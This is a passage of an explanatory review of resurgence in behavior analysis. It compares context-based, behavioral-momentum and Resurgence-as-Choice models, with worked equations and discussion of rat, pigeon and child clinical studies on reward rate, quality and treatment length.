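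### Two changes at once

If a delay, a new room and the loss of the replacement's reward are all changes of context, two of them together should bring back more of the old behavior than one alone.

Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested this with 80 university students, who shot down planes in a game by clicking keys on a screen. One key worked for the first 12 planes, and only a different key worked for the next 24. The test was four more planes, each on screen for four seconds. Half of the students took it immediately, and the other half came back for it 48 hours later. During the test, the second key kept working for 20 students in each half and stopped working for the other 20.

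The group with neither change did not go back to the old key. The delay alone brought some clicking back, and so did the loss of the working key. The students who had both changes clicked the old key 19.7 times a minute, significantly more than any other group. The rates for the two groups with one change added up to 21.6, not significantly different from 19.7, so Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues concluded that the effects were additive.

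The conclusion that two changes are worse than one looks sound, but the conclusion about whether their effects add is less certain. The test lasted only 16 seconds, so 19.7 clicks a minute is about five clicks. Adding the two rates also double-counts any clicking that would have happened without a change. If students with no change clicked the old key more than about twice a minute, the combined increase would be larger than the sum of the separate increases.

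According to Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues, Ritchey and colleagues did find a more than additive effect. Adults pressed on-screen buttons for points. They learned the old response in context A, then learned the replacement in context B, where the old response no longer earned points. In the test, some returned to A and others stayed in B. In each context, the replacement kept earning points for some people and stopped earning them for others. People who both returned to A and stopped earning points for the replacement made the old response more than the combined total of the two groups that had only one of these changes.

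This matters for treatment because changes tend to happen at the same time. A child who has been away from therapy over a holiday may come back to a parent who is out of practice at granting requests. Testing the effect of a missed request on an ordinary day in the clinic could easily underestimate the risk of resurgence.

But combined changes don't always produce more of the old behavior. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues cite an experiment by Sweeney and Shahan (2015) as an exception. In another experiment, from 2018, the old response resurged substantially more when the surroundings stayed the same throughout than when each of the three phases had its own. A simple reading of the context account predicts the opposite. Unfamiliar surroundings may also weaken what the animal learned in Phase 1, so that it loses some of the urge to respond along with some of the restraint. But if so, a new context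 can either increase or decrease the old response, and the account doesn't predict which.

### What counts as a context?

The main objection to Bouton's view is that, without a way to measure how different two contexts are, it can explain almost any result afterwards. A context can be a room, a drug, a mood, the time since the last session, or the food another lever produces. If the old behavior returns, the explanation is that the context changed enough for the animal to notice, and if it doesn't, that the change was too small. The view also does not predict how many presses to expect.

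Winterbauer and Bouton found similar resurgence after a VI 10 s schedule and a VI 30 s schedule, although losing a pellet every ten seconds on average seems a bigger change than losing one every thirty. Trask and colleagues admit that such results are difficult for both their account and the momentum model.

Epstein's six pigeons, which Trask and colleagues don't discuss, seem harder to explain with this view. The birds had stopped pecking in sessions with no food at all, so losing the replacement's reward put them back in the conditions in which they had learned not to peck, yet they pecked again. A defender of the view could say that the rewards for the replacement had reinstated pecking, or that pecking had recovered by itself with time. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither treats the loss of the replacement's reward as the change that mattered.

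Bouton and colleagues have a good reply to the charge that the account can explain anything. In a well-designed experiment, they can predict which group will show more resurgence, though not how much more. They predicted that sucrose would work and grain wouldn't, and the result could have proved them wrong. They also point to experiments in which some Phase 2 sessions had little or no reward for the replacement. Those sessions reduced resurgence in ways the momentum model did not predict.

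They also doubt that the idea can easily be added to the momentum model. Its equation could include a term for how similar Phase 3 is to Phase 2. But in that model food suppresses the old response directly, without any learning, so it isn't clear what the animal would carry over from one phase to the next.

The lack of numbers is a gap in the account as it stands, not something that follows from the idea. Donoso, Packheiser and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction*, built a simple mathematical model of ABA renewal, based on pigeons that chose between a left and a right key after seeing a picture. The white light in the box marked context A, and a colored light marked the context in which one of the learned choices stopped earning food. The model treats the light as one more stimulus, alongside the picture. Each possible choice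 has an activation:

$$m = \max(0,\; E - I + \varepsilon)$$

Here $E$ is the total excitation from everything the pigeon can see, $I$ is the total inhibition, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise between 0 and 1. The pigeon makes whichever choice has the higher activation.

Suppose the picture excites the left choice by 2 and has no effect on the right, and that after extinction under a red light, the red light inhibits the left choice by 2.5. Under the red light, the left choice has a value of −0.5 plus noise and the right choice has only noise, so the pigeon goes left about one time in eight. When the white light comes back on, the inhibition is gone. The left choice is then at least 2 and the right is at most 1, so the pigeon goes left every time. If some of the inhibition had gone to the picture instead of the light, renewal would be weaker, so the model can produce different amounts of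 renewal.

Donoso and colleagues modeled colored lights, not the loss of the food earned by the replacement behavior. Shahan's own later choice model, RaC2, includes the presence or absence of that food as a signal.

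## Third view: the learner is choosing between two histories

Shahan and Craig proposed in 2017 that resurgence happens because the animal compares its options. A rat with two levers divides its time between them according to how much food each has produced, with recent sessions counting most. When the second lever stops producing food, it loses its advantage, and the rat spends more time on the first lever even though that lever is no better than before.

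They called this model Resurgence as Choice, or RaC. According to Utah State University's *Timothy Shahan Lab*, Shahan's group developed it because they and others had noticed several shortcomings in the momentum model.

### The matching law

The model starts from a rule that the psychologist Richard Herrnstein published in 1961. If an animal can respond in two ways, and each way earns rewards at its own rate, the matching law predicts that

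$$\frac{B_1}{B_1 + B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the amounts of behavior the animal gives to the two options and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates of reward it gets from them. A pigeon that gets 40 rewards an hour from one key and 20 from another should make two-thirds of its pecks on the first.

Real animals often deviate from this, so researchers commonly use a more general version:

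$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = b\left(\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)^{s}$$

Here $b$ is a bias toward one option that is unrelated to reward, such as a preference for the left side, and $s$ is the animal's sensitivity to the difference in reward. With $s$ = 0.5, a key that gives four times as much food gets only twice as many pecks. Van Allsburg and Shahan (2025), in *Further examining how animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time*, note that matching is so common among vertebrates, even in animals new to the task, that some researchers think it is innate.

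Rewards also differ in size, quality and delay. Many later models therefore replace the rate of reward with "value", a single quantity that combines everything that makes an option worth choosing. RaC also uses value, although in practice this is usually an average rate of reward.

The matching law describes animals whose options have been stable for a while. In a resurgence experiment the options change twice, so the model also needs a rule for how an animal combines its experiences from different times.

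### How the past is weighted

Van Allsburg and Shahan (2024), in *How do animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time*, describe an experiment by Devenport and Devenport with wild squirrels and chipmunks. The animals found sunflower seeds at one feeding stand, and then at another for an equally long time. Soon afterwards, they went only to the stand that had held seeds most recently. After a longer delay, they chose the two about equally. In a further experiment, the animals never chose a third stand that had always been empty, so they weren't searching everywhere.

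Devenport and Devenport explained this with the temporal weighting rule, in which the weight of an experience depends on how recent it is compared with the others. An hour after lunch, breakfast is several times as long ago as lunch, but a month later the two are almost equally distant. Shahan and Craig's version of the rule is

$$w_x = \frac{1/t_x^{\,c}}{\sum_i 1/t_i^{\,c}}, \qquad c = \lambda r + 1$$

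and the value of a response is

$$V = \sum_x w_x R_x$$

The terms are:

- $w_x$ is the weight of session $x$. The weights of all the sessions add up to 1.
- $t_x$ is how many sessions ago session $x$ was, plus 1. The current session has $t$ = 1, the one before it has $t$ = 2, and so on.
- $c$ sets how steeply weight declines with age.
- $r$ is the average rate of reinforcement that the response has earned so far, and $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much this affects $c$. A response that has earned a lot of food has a higher $c$, so its recent sessions count for more.
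- $R_x$ is the rate of reinforcement that the response earned in session $x$.

The more common way to average past rewards is exponential. After each session, the animal moves its estimate for each response a fixed fraction of the way toward what that response just earned. Van Allsburg and Shahan note that such models dominate research on foraging and are common in neuroscience and artificial intelligence. But an exponential average combined with the matching law can't produce resurgence. Suppose the animal moves its estimates halfway each time, and that the old response earns 60 rewards an hour for three sessions and the replacement then earns 60 for three more. The estimates end up at about 6.6 and 52.5, so the old response gets 11% of the animal's behavior. Each session without any reward then halves both estimates, to 3.3 and 26.3 after the first, so their ratio stays the same and the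 old response keeps getting 11%.

This conclusion depends on the matching law. Some models instead use a softmax rule, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{V/\tau}$, where $\tau$ (tau) sets how random the choices are. Choices then depend on the difference between the values, and that difference shrinks when both values halve. With $\tau$ = 20 and a third option that has never been rewarded, the old response rises from 9% to 20% of choices after one unrewarded session, but the third option also rises, from 6% to 17%. Rats and pigeons usually return to the old response much more than to a control response, which is a reason to prefer RaC's combination of rules for these animals.

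### A worked example

RaC turns the values into a rate of responding with one more equation:

$$B_T = \frac{kV_T}{V_T + V_{Alt} + 1/A}, \qquad A = a(V_T + V_{Alt})$$

- $B_T$ is the rate of the old response, in responses per minute.
- $V_T$ and $V_{Alt}$ are the values of the old response and the replacement.
- $k$ is the total rate at which the animal would respond if it did nothing else.
- $A$ is arousal, or how much the current values energize the animal. The constant $a$ sets how strongly they do so.

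The term $1/A$ can represent how strongly the animal is drawn to everything else it might do, such as grooming or sitting in a corner. These activities compete with both responses, and $1/A$ grows when the values of the two responses fall.

The example with three sessions of each kind shows how this works. Assume $c$ is fixed at 1, so the weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. At the end of Phase 2, the six sessions have weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. The old response earned 60 an hour in the three oldest sessions, so its value is

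$$60 \times \frac{1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6}{2.45} \approx 15.1$$

The replacement has the rest, 44.9. The old response therefore has a 25% share of the total value.

In the next session, neither response is rewarded. This session takes the largest weight, and every earlier session is now one step older. The old response's value falls by 22%, to 11.8, and the replacement's falls by 44%, to 25.1, so the old response's share rises to 32%. The replacement's value falls more because its last rewarded session moves from $t$ = 1 to $t$ = 2, which halves that session's weight before rescaling. The old response's last rewarded session moves from $t$ = 4 to $t$ = 5, which reduces its weight much less.

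The table continues the example with $k$ = 100 and $a$ = 0.005, both chosen for illustration. The last column is for a rat that had the same first three sessions but never had a replacement behavior.

| Session | Value of old response | Value of replacement | Share of old response | Old responses per minute | Same, without a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (end of Phase 1) | 60 | 0 | 100% | 95 | 95 |
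| 4 | 31.2 | 28.8 | 52% | 49 | 83 |
| 6 (end of Phase 2) | 15.1 | 44.9 | 25% | 24 | 53 |
| 7 (start of Phase 3) | 11.8 | 25.1 | 32% | 28 | 41 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 17.3 | 36% | 28 | 32 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 38% | 26 | 24 |
| 13 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 43% | 16 | 10 |
| 16 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 44% | 11 | 6 |

The old response's share keeps rising toward 50%, because in the long run the two histories look equally old. If the rate of responding depended only on this share, the rat would end up pressing both levers equally and never stop. The $1/A$ term prevents this. At the end of Phase 2, the two levers are worth 60 together and $1/A$ is about 3, so only 5% of the rat's behavior goes elsewhere. By session 16, the levers are worth 8 and $1/A$ is 25, so about three-quarters of its behavior goes elsewhere. The old response rises and then falls because its share of the pressing grows while the total amount of pressing shrinks.

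The rat without a replacement slows down, as the animals in Leitenberg's early experiments did. From session 9 onward, though, it presses the old lever less than the rat that had a replacement. This happens in the model because the reinforcers the replacement used to earn still arouse the rat that had one, and some of the resulting activity goes to the old lever. The momentum model produces a similar effect.

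The increase in the table is small, partly because $c$ is only 1. If $c$ is 2, older sessions count for much less, which makes the replacement look more successful during treatment. But the old response's share then nearly doubles, from 9% to 17%, when the replacement stops earning food.

The model doesn't always predict an increase, however. When $a$ is 0.001 instead of 0.005, the old response falls from 19.7 a minute to 18.4 in the first session of Phase 3, because the rat's total responding on the two levers falls faster than the old lever's share of it grows. This may describe learners who don't go back to the old response, like the two participants who kept trying their new requests, but we can't use the model to identify them in advance.

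### Adding what the rewards signal

The 2017 model doesn't account for what an animal might learn from the pattern of rewards. This matters most for on/off training, in which sessions that reward the replacement alternate with sessions that don't. In the model, the sessions without reward lower the replacement's average value, so the old response should look better by comparison. But several experiments have found that rats with on/off training return to the old response less.

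In a slightly longer example, two rats each get three sessions of reward for the old response. Over the next five sessions, one rat is rewarded for the replacement in every session and the other only in the first, third and fifth. With the same settings as before, the 2017 equations predict 18 old responses a minute in the first session of Phase 3 for the rat with steady reward and 23 for the rat with on/off training, which is the wrong order.

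In 2020, Shahan, Browning and Nall revised the model and called it Resurgence as Choice in Context, or RaC2. They borrowed from Bouton's group the idea that on/off training teaches an animal two things. When the replacement is producing food, the old response isn't. When the replacement isn't producing food, the old response isn't either. *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* gives the current equations:

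$$B_T = \frac{kV_T}{V_T + d_1V_{Alt} + d_0/A}$$

$$B_{Alt} = \frac{kd_1V_{Alt}}{V_T + d_1V_{Alt} + d_0/A}$$

$B_{Alt}$ is the rate of the replacement. The new terms, $d_1$ and $d_0$, are learned biases:

- $d_1$ multiplies the value of the replacement. It is the bias toward the replacement that comes from learning that, while the replacement is producing food, the old response isn't. When $d_1$ is larger, the animal makes the replacement more and the old response less.
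- $d_0$ multiplies the pull of everything else. It is the bias toward making neither response, and it comes from learning that no food for the replacement means no food at all. When $d_0$ is larger, both responses decrease.

If both are 1, the equations are the same as in 2017. The biases grow with experience:

$$d_1 = d_m(1 - e^{-x_{on}}), \qquad d_0 = d_m(1 - e^{-x_{off}})$$

Here $x_{on}$ and $x_{off}$ are the numbers of sessions with and without reward for the replacement, and $d_m$ is the highest level either bias can reach. A bias reaches 63% of that level after one session of the relevant kind, 86% after two and 95% after three. Most of the learning therefore happens early, and a tenth on/off cycle should add almost nothing.

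Suppose that each bias acts only while its own signal is present, and that the other bias equals 1 during that time. The estimates of $d_m$ from the *Contingency discrimination training* experiment are 2.70 for rats whose replacement behavior earned food in every session and 10.30 for rats that alternated between half-hour sessions with and without food for the replacement. The table applies these estimates to the example with five Phase 2 sessions.

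| Old responses per minute | Last session of Phase 2 | First session of Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 model, steady reward | 15 | 18 |
| 2017 model, on/off training | 20 | 23 |
| RaC2, steady reward | 6 | 17 |
| RaC2, on/off training | 3 | 8 |

RaC2 now predicts the right order. It also predicts more resurgence after steady reward than the 2017 model did, because losing the replacement's food both lowers the replacement's value and removes the signal that discouraged the rat from pressing the old lever. The loss of that signal is close to Bouton's explanation of resurgence, so RaC2 partly combines the two views.

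### Extinction bursts

Some clinical researchers now call the combination of the matching law and the weighting rule the temporally weighted matching law. The more general name makes sense because Shahan has also used this approach to explain extinction bursts, which are increases in a behavior just after it stops earning a reward. A child whose screaming used to get attention may scream more when parents start ignoring it, and this sometimes makes parents give up.

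Not every behavior has a burst, and a common explanation, frustration, doesn't make clear when to expect one. Shahan's explanation is that collecting and consuming a reward is an activity that takes time. A rat on a very rich schedule spends much of a session at the food tray. In the simplest version of the theory, eating has the same value as pressing, so the two compete equally. When the food stops, eating no longer competes with pressing, and the rat has more time to press. But the value of pressing falls with every minute that it earns nothing, so the burst is short.

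On a lean schedule, the rat spends little time eating, so stopping the food frees little time and there may be no burst. Rewarding a replacement behavior should also prevent or reduce a burst, because the animal still has something else to do. The Shahan laboratory is running many experiments to test the theory.

RaC usually measures time in whole sessions, so it can't explain what happens within one. The hour in which Epstein's pigeon switched abruptly from the center key to the right one would be a single session with pecks on both keys. Shahan measured time in minutes for extinction bursts, and doing the same here might work better, but the model would still predict a smooth rise in the old key's share, which doesn't look much like the pigeon's sudden switch.

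### Does the weighting rule hold over weeks?

The weighting rule also predicts, apart from resurgence, that time alone should change what an animal prefers. If $t$ counts days and the rat in the first worked example stays in its home cage for 30 days after Phase 2, its six sessions are 31 to 36 days old instead of 1 to 6. They are then weighted almost equally, and the old response's share rises from 25% to 48%.

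Animals do return to earlier preferences after delays of up to two days. Van Allsburg and Shahan cite experiments that found this in dogs, horses, mice, rats and pigeons, with results that mostly fit the rule. The 2024 study tested much longer delays. In its third experiment, rats spent 14 days with one lever on a VI 10 s schedule and a second on VI 90 s, then two days with the schedules swapped. After 1, 3, 8 or 32 days in their home cages, each rat had a session in which neither lever produced food.

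Over all 16 days, the first lever would have produced about four times as much food as the second if the rats had collected everything available. The rule therefore predicts that they would strongly prefer the first lever again after a long delay. They did move away from the lever that had been better most recently, which an exponential average can't explain, but they only moved toward treating the levers equally.

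The rats' preference may drift because they forget which lever is which, or because they start exploring at random when their information is old. The 2025 study ruled out two simple versions of this explanation. Time alone did not make the rats indifferent, and the drift did not depend on whether the levers had changed during training. A third experiment was designed to distinguish a drift toward random choice from a return to the older preference, but its results were inconclusive. Van Allsburg and Shahan point out that a partial return to an old preference looks the same in either case.

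A typical resurgence experiment tests rats the day after Phase 2, so the problem with long delays may not matter much there. It matters more for RaC's predictions about a patient who returns to treatment after a month away. Those predictions deserve little confidence until someone can explain the rats' behavior.

### How much do the equations explain?

The laboratory's most recent test of RaC2 used 49 rats in five groups that differed in the length of their sessions without reward. The model accounted for 94% of the variance in both responses, but most of that variance probably comes from large changes that any reasonable model would get right, such as the collapse of the old response in Phase 2. The model missed some smaller patterns. In the group with five-minute sessions without reward, the old response rose more during those sessions than the model predicted, and in the group with half-hour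 sessions, it rose and fell less than predicted.

The fit to 205 data points used only five adjustable numbers: $k$, $a$, $\lambda$ and two values of $d_m$, one for the group with steady reward and one for the group with equal sessions of each kind. Shahan and colleagues got the values for the other three groups by drawing a straight line between those two, so they could not adjust each group separately. They had some independent reason for using a straight line, since earlier work with sounds as signals had found that discrimination improves in proportion to how long the "no food" signal lasts compared with the "food" signal.

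A more serious concern is that the benefit of on/off training in RaC2 comes almost entirely from the higher $d_m$. In the example above, the training reduced the old response in Phase 3 from 17 a minute to 8. If both rats have the same $d_m$ of 2.70, the rate is about 17 for each, and the benefit disappears. The growth of the biases with experience therefore contributes almost nothing here. The researchers estimated the higher $d_m$ from rats that were already known to benefit from the training, so RaC2 describes the benefit well but doesn't really predict it. It could predict the effects of session lengths that no one has tried, though, and that would be a fairer test.

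The constant $a$ causes a problem similar to the one $p$ causes in the momentum model. With $a$ = 0.005, a replacement makes the old response fade much faster. With $a$ = 0.001 and ten sessions in each of the first two phases, the 2017 equations instead reproduce the slower decline of Winterbauer and Bouton's rats, along with a small return. The model applies more widely because it can fit opposite results in Phase 2, but those results then provide little evidence about whether it is right.

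Some of the evidence from Bouton's laboratory is also awkward for a theory based on value. If only the value of the food matters, free grain should have held down the old response about as well as free sucrose, provided the rats liked both about equally. RaC2 could explain why it didn't if only the replacement's own food counts as the signal for $d_1$, but its equations don't specify this. Whoever applies them has to decide what the signal is, and critics object to the same freedom in Bouton's idea of context.

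Resurgence after free food is also a problem for RaC, because Epstein and Skinner's pigeons had no replacement response to choose. A defender of RaC could borrow from the theory of extinction bursts and treat waiting at the feeder and eating as the second option. This seems reasonable, and would fit Winterbauer and Bouton's finding that resurgence was similar after earned and free food. But RaC's equations calculate value from the reward that a response earns, so they would need a rule for assigning free food to an activity.

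The model also predicts that an animal will never make a response that has never earned anything, because its value is zero. This is nearly true of Epstein's pigeons but clearly false of the human adults who returned to the old response no more than to one that had never worked. The model could allow for such behavior by including more activities. An article abstract posted on Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* proposes adding "induction" to RaC, meaning that food and other biologically important events bring out a range of activities, including some that never produced those events. On this account, resurgence is one part of a wider change in everything the animal does when the food gets worse. This may be more realistic, but a model with a value for every activity would have even more numbers to estimate.

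## Whether richer or longer reward for the replacement makes the return larger

All three views predict that the old response will return more after rich reward for the replacement than after lean reward. In the momentum model, every reinforcer the replacement earns makes the old response more persistent. On the context account, a rat that has been getting a pellet every ten seconds will notice when the pellets stop. The test is less of a change for a rat on VI 120 s, which has already learned not to press during long stretches without food. In the choice model, a richly rewarded replacement loses more value when its reward stops, and that value can come from larger or better rewards as well as more frequent ones.

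The views differ more on the length of treatment. Suppose a rat's old response is rewarded for 12 sessions, and the old response and its replacement each earn 120 reinforcers an hour while they are being rewarded. With the values from the earlier examples, the momentum model predicts that the old response will return at 43% of its original rate if the replacement loses its reward after 4 sessions, 11% after 12 sessions and 0.2% after 36. The 2017 choice model predicts 47%, 22% and 8%. Its decline is slower because the old rewards lose influence according to their relative age, which changes less with each extra session. The context account gives no clear reason for longer treatment to help, since the rat learns nothing about sessions without food from more sessions with it.

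### Rate

In most of the early evidence, the old response returned less when the replacement had been reinforced less often. *Role of the discriminative properties of the reinforcer in resurgence* (Bouton and Trask, 2015) cites an experiment by Leitenberg and colleagues (1975) in which the old response returned less after VI 240 s than after VI 30 s, and one by Sweeney and Shahan (2013) that found resurgence after VI 10 s but none after VI 100 s. But in Winterbauer and Bouton's rats, the old response returned about equally after VI 10 s and VI 30 s.

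Bouton and Trask (2016) tested the schedules in between, in the same paper as their grain and sucrose experiment. Thirty-two rats pressed a lever on VI 30 s for twelve half-hour sessions. In the next ten sessions that lever produced nothing, and a second lever produced pellets on VI 30 s, 60 s, 90 s or 120 s, with eight rats on each schedule. When the second lever also stopped producing pellets, the rats in the VI 30 s and VI 60 s groups went back to pressing the first lever. The other two groups showed no significant increase in pressing it.

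Bouton and Trask describe this as a linear decline in resurgence as the interval gets longer. But their test statistics imply that pressing rose by about 2.6 presses a minute after VI 30 s, 4.6 after VI 60 s and no more than about one after each of the leaner schedules. The richest schedule didn't produce the largest return, which could easily be chance with eight rats in a group, but the results look as much like a sudden drop between 60 and 90 seconds as a steady decline.

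Some of the return may also have had causes other than the loss of the pellets. Averaged over the groups, pressing on the old lever rose from 4.2 a minute at the end of the ninth session to 5.9 at the start of the tenth, while presses on the second lever still produced pellets. The average rise in the test was only slightly larger, about 2.1 presses a minute. Bouton and Trask acknowledge that spontaneous recovery could have contributed. They point out that the groups began to differ significantly only in the test, which is a fair reason to think the schedules mattered. However, the experiment can't distinguish between the momentum model and the context account, because both predicted less resurgence after lean reward.

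In 2016 Craig and Shahan published a more demanding test, *Behavioral momentum theory fails to account for the effects of reinforcement rate on resurgence*. Rats first pressed a lever for food on a rich or a lean schedule. Pressing then stopped producing food, and poking their noses into a hole produced it at a high rate, at a low rate or not at all. Among the rats that got no food for nose poking, pressing died out faster after the rich schedule than after the lean one, which is the reverse of what the momentum model normally predicts.

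The old response resurged only in rats that had received food for nose poking at a high rate, because they had been pressing less beforehand. Once the food stopped, they pressed no more than the low-rate rats. The momentum equation predicts the level of the old response in Phase 3 as well as the increase. In the earlier example, that level was 27% of the original rate after 360 reinforcers an hour and 10% after 30. The equal levels therefore count against the equation, even though the difference in resurgence seems to support it.

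Adults in a laboratory also went back to an old response more after rich reward for its replacement. In *A quantitative analysis of the effects of target- and alternative-reinforcement rate*, Montague and colleagues (2025) compared four groups, one for each combination of a high or low rate of reward for the old response and a high or low rate for the replacement. When all reward stopped, the old response returned only in the two groups that had earned high-rate reward for the replacement. Of those two, it returned more in the group that had also earned high-rate reward for the old response.

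RaC2 got the details wrong, predicting too little of the old response in Phase 3 and too much of the replacement. The fit improved when Montague and colleagues let the model credit some of the rewards to the wrong response. People could plausibly make this mistake, since someone who presses one button and then another just before earning points may not know which press earned them. But the change also adds another adjustable parameter to the model.

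### How large the cut is

In treatment, the replacement's reward often falls without stopping, so the size of the cut matters as well as the starting rate. In *Resurgence and downshifts in alternative reinforcement rate*, Shahan, Browning and colleagues (2020) trained rats to press one lever on VI 30 s, then extinguished that response while a second lever produced food on VI 10 s. Next, some rats stayed on VI 10 s, others moved to VI 20 s, 40 s or 80 s, and the rest got no more food. Pressing on the old lever increased exponentially with the size of the cut, so each further pellet lost added more pressing than the one before.

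The matching law helps to explain this. VI 10 s allows up to 360 pellets an hour, VI 20 s up to 180, VI 40 s up to 90 and VI 80 s up to 45. If the old response still has a value of 10, and we ignore everything else the rat might do, the old response's share is 2.7% on VI 10 s, 5.3% on VI 20 s, 10% on VI 40 s and 18% on VI 80 s. Each halving of the pellet rate nearly doubles the share, although the first halving removes 180 pellets an hour and the third only 45.

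RaC2 described the rats' behavior well, but the exponential shape is not much evidence for it over the momentum model, because the momentum equation also has the replacement's current reward rate in an exponent. Whichever model is right, a therapist who thins reward in equal steps should probably expect more resurgence from the last steps than from the first.

Cutting the size of a reward has a similar effect in people. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Resurgence Following Downshifts in Alternative-Reinforcer Magnitude*, Ritchey (2021) recruited participants by crowdsourcing and reduced the number of points they earned for pressing a replacement button. They went back to pressing the old button, and did so more after larger reductions.

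### What lean reward costs

A drawback of using lean reward from the start is that it suppresses the old response more slowly during treatment, as the momentum model predicts. *Effects of Differential Rates of Alternative Reinforcement on Resurgence of Human Behavior* (2017) summarizes animal research showing that richer reward suppresses the old response faster and more completely.

The trade-off can favor rich reward even if the momentum model is right. In the model's earlier example, the replacement earned 360 reinforcers an hour on the rich schedule and 30 on the lean one. Over ten treatment sessions, a child on the rich schedule would hit about 0.16 times as much in total as in one ordinary session before treatment, and a child on the lean schedule about 1.6 times as much. If requests then went unanswered for three sessions, the child on the rich schedule would hit more during those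 sessions, but that child's total since the start of treatment would still be only half the other's. The lean schedule would lead to less hitting overall only if requests went unanswered for about 13 sessions in a row.

These figures are based on made-up values and assume that every blow is equally harmful. A blow in a padded therapy room, with trained staff present, may do less damage than one at home. Lean reward also slows the decline of the old response more in some experiments than in others. In Bouton and Trask's experiment, the old response declined about as fast on VI 120 s as on VI 30 s.

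### Size and quality

Larger rewards seem to act much like more frequent ones. *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* (Romani, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats first pressed a lever for one pellet and then earned either one pellet or five for the replacement. Five pellets suppressed the old response more than one did, but led to more resurgence later.

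Higher-quality replacement rewards may also make the return larger. *Resurgence Following Higher or Lower Quality Alternative Reinforcement* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) used the bias term in the matching law to measure how much rats preferred one reward to another. According to Romani, the rats that received the higher-quality reward returned more to the old response, and Shahan's group concluded that quality works the same way as rate and size.

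Romani tried this with three children with developmental disabilities: Diego (14), Daniel (8) and Tilly (9). Each child chose between pairs of activities to identify a favorite and a least favorite. Romani then raised the number of button presses required for each activity until the child stopped pressing. Diego kept pressing for YouTube videos until the requirement reached 500 presses, but gave up on LEGO at 50. Tilly's limits were 100 presses for coloring and 10 for toy dinosaurs.

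In the main experiment, pressing one button earned 20 seconds of an activity on a VI 30 s schedule, then pressing a second button did, and finally neither did. The children did this once with the better activity and once with the worse one, using buttons of different colors. The table gives presses per minute on the old button.

| Child | Better activity, Phase 2 | Better activity, Phase 3 | Worse activity, Phase 2 | Worse activity, Phase 3 |
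|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diego | 0.2 | 42.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Daniel | 2.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Tilly | 8.2 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

Romani reports more resurgence with the better activity for all three. The difference is large for Diego and Daniel but less convincing for Tilly, who on average pressed the old button slightly less in Phase 3 than in Phase 2. Romani scored resurgence by comparing the last session of Phase 2 with the first of Phase 3, and averages can hide a brief rise. Diego also pressed the replacement button 61 times a minute after the videos stopped, up from 22, so part of the return may have been a general burst of pressing. The experiment had no third button to check this.

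The design has a bigger problem as a test of the replacement's reward, because the old button and its replacement both earned the better activity. The children may have returned to the old button because it used to earn something they really liked. A better test would have let a child earn LEGO with the first button and videos with the second.

### Duration

Longer treatment has reduced resurgence less than hoped. Trask and colleagues describe an experiment by Winterbauer, Lucke and Bouton (2013) in which rats spent 4, 12 or 36 sessions earning food for every ten presses on a replacement lever. The three groups returned to the old lever about equally. Training the old response for longer did increase its return. The momentum model, with the values used above, predicts that the old response would be about 200 times as frequent after 4 sessions of treatment as after 36. Even the choice model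 predicts a sixfold difference. Trask and colleagues suggest that duration might matter more when the replacement's reward is lean.

Later results are mixed. The study that introduced RaC2 found slightly less resurgence after longer treatment, and Mitteer and colleagues also cite Smith and Greer (2022) as evidence of some improvement. But when Greer and colleagues (2023) compared a much wider range of treatment lengths in children with destructive behavior, they found no consistent effect. Laureano and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 clinical cases and found only a weak, statistically nonsignificant correlation between time in treatment and the size of the return. Therapists may spend longer on the hardest cases, which could hide a benefit in clinical records, but that can't explain the result with rats.

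### Four strategies tried with children

Mitteer and colleagues provide the most direct clinical evidence on rate and duration. In August 2026 they brought together four of their group's studies and three new cases, covering 24 children aged 3 to 16. The studies tested three strategies based on the momentum model: rewarding the problem behavior less often before treatment, rewarding requests less often during treatment, and treating for longer. A fourth strategy combined all three. Fisher and colleagues had tried the combination first, with four children.

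Each child served as their own comparison. The therapist used the strategy being tested in a room with, for example, yellow lights and posters, and the ordinary version in a room with blue ones. The schedules varied by child. Before treatment, the problem behavior might earn a toy on VI 90 s in one room and VI 20 s in the other. During treatment, requests might earn it on VI 72 s or VI 4 s. To test longer treatment, the therapists ran three times as many sessions in one room as in the other. Finally, neither hitting nor asking worked in either room, as when a tablet's battery has run out.

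Mitteer and colleagues compared the first three of these final sessions in each room. They left out three children who showed little or no return in either room, because a strategy had little or nothing to reduce. For the remaining 21, they measured the return both as a proportion of the child's rate before treatment in the same room and as responses per minute. A negative median in the table means that the return was larger with the strategy than without it.

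| Strategy | Children with a smaller return, as a proportion | Median reduction, as a proportion | Children with a smaller return, in responses per minute | Median reduction, in responses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaner reward for the old behavior | 6 of 6 | 67% | 3 of 6 | 10% |
| Leaner reward for the replacement | 1 of 3 | −97% | 1 of 3 | −48% |
| Longer treatment | 4 of 6 | 47% | 4 of 6 | 37% |
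| All three | 6 of 6 | 64% | 4 of 6 | 32% |

The two measures disagree because the leaner schedule before treatment changed the rate of hitting that later rates were divided by. Children tended to hit more when hitting worked less often, perhaps because they spent more of the session without what they wanted. The same amount of hitting later was then a smaller proportion of the earlier rate.

For a boy called Owen, the strategy reduced the return of destructive behavior as a proportion of its earlier rate, but the actual rate was slightly higher, at 11 times a minute in the room where the therapists had used the strategy and 9.8 in the other. For Erica, a 16-year-old who had all three strategies, the improvement held on both measures, with 1 response a minute compared with 5.5.

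When measured in responses per minute, which matters more for a child's safety, leaner reward before treatment helped three of six children, the number expected by chance. The combined strategy did a little better, but a strategy with no effect would appear to help at least four of six children about a third of the time.

The leaner schedule also has a drawback before treatment starts. While on it, the children whose therapists changed only the schedule were destructive an average of 6.3 times a minute. Mitteer and colleagues suggest that clinicians might reserve this strategy for behavior that isn't dangerous, such as ripping up paper.

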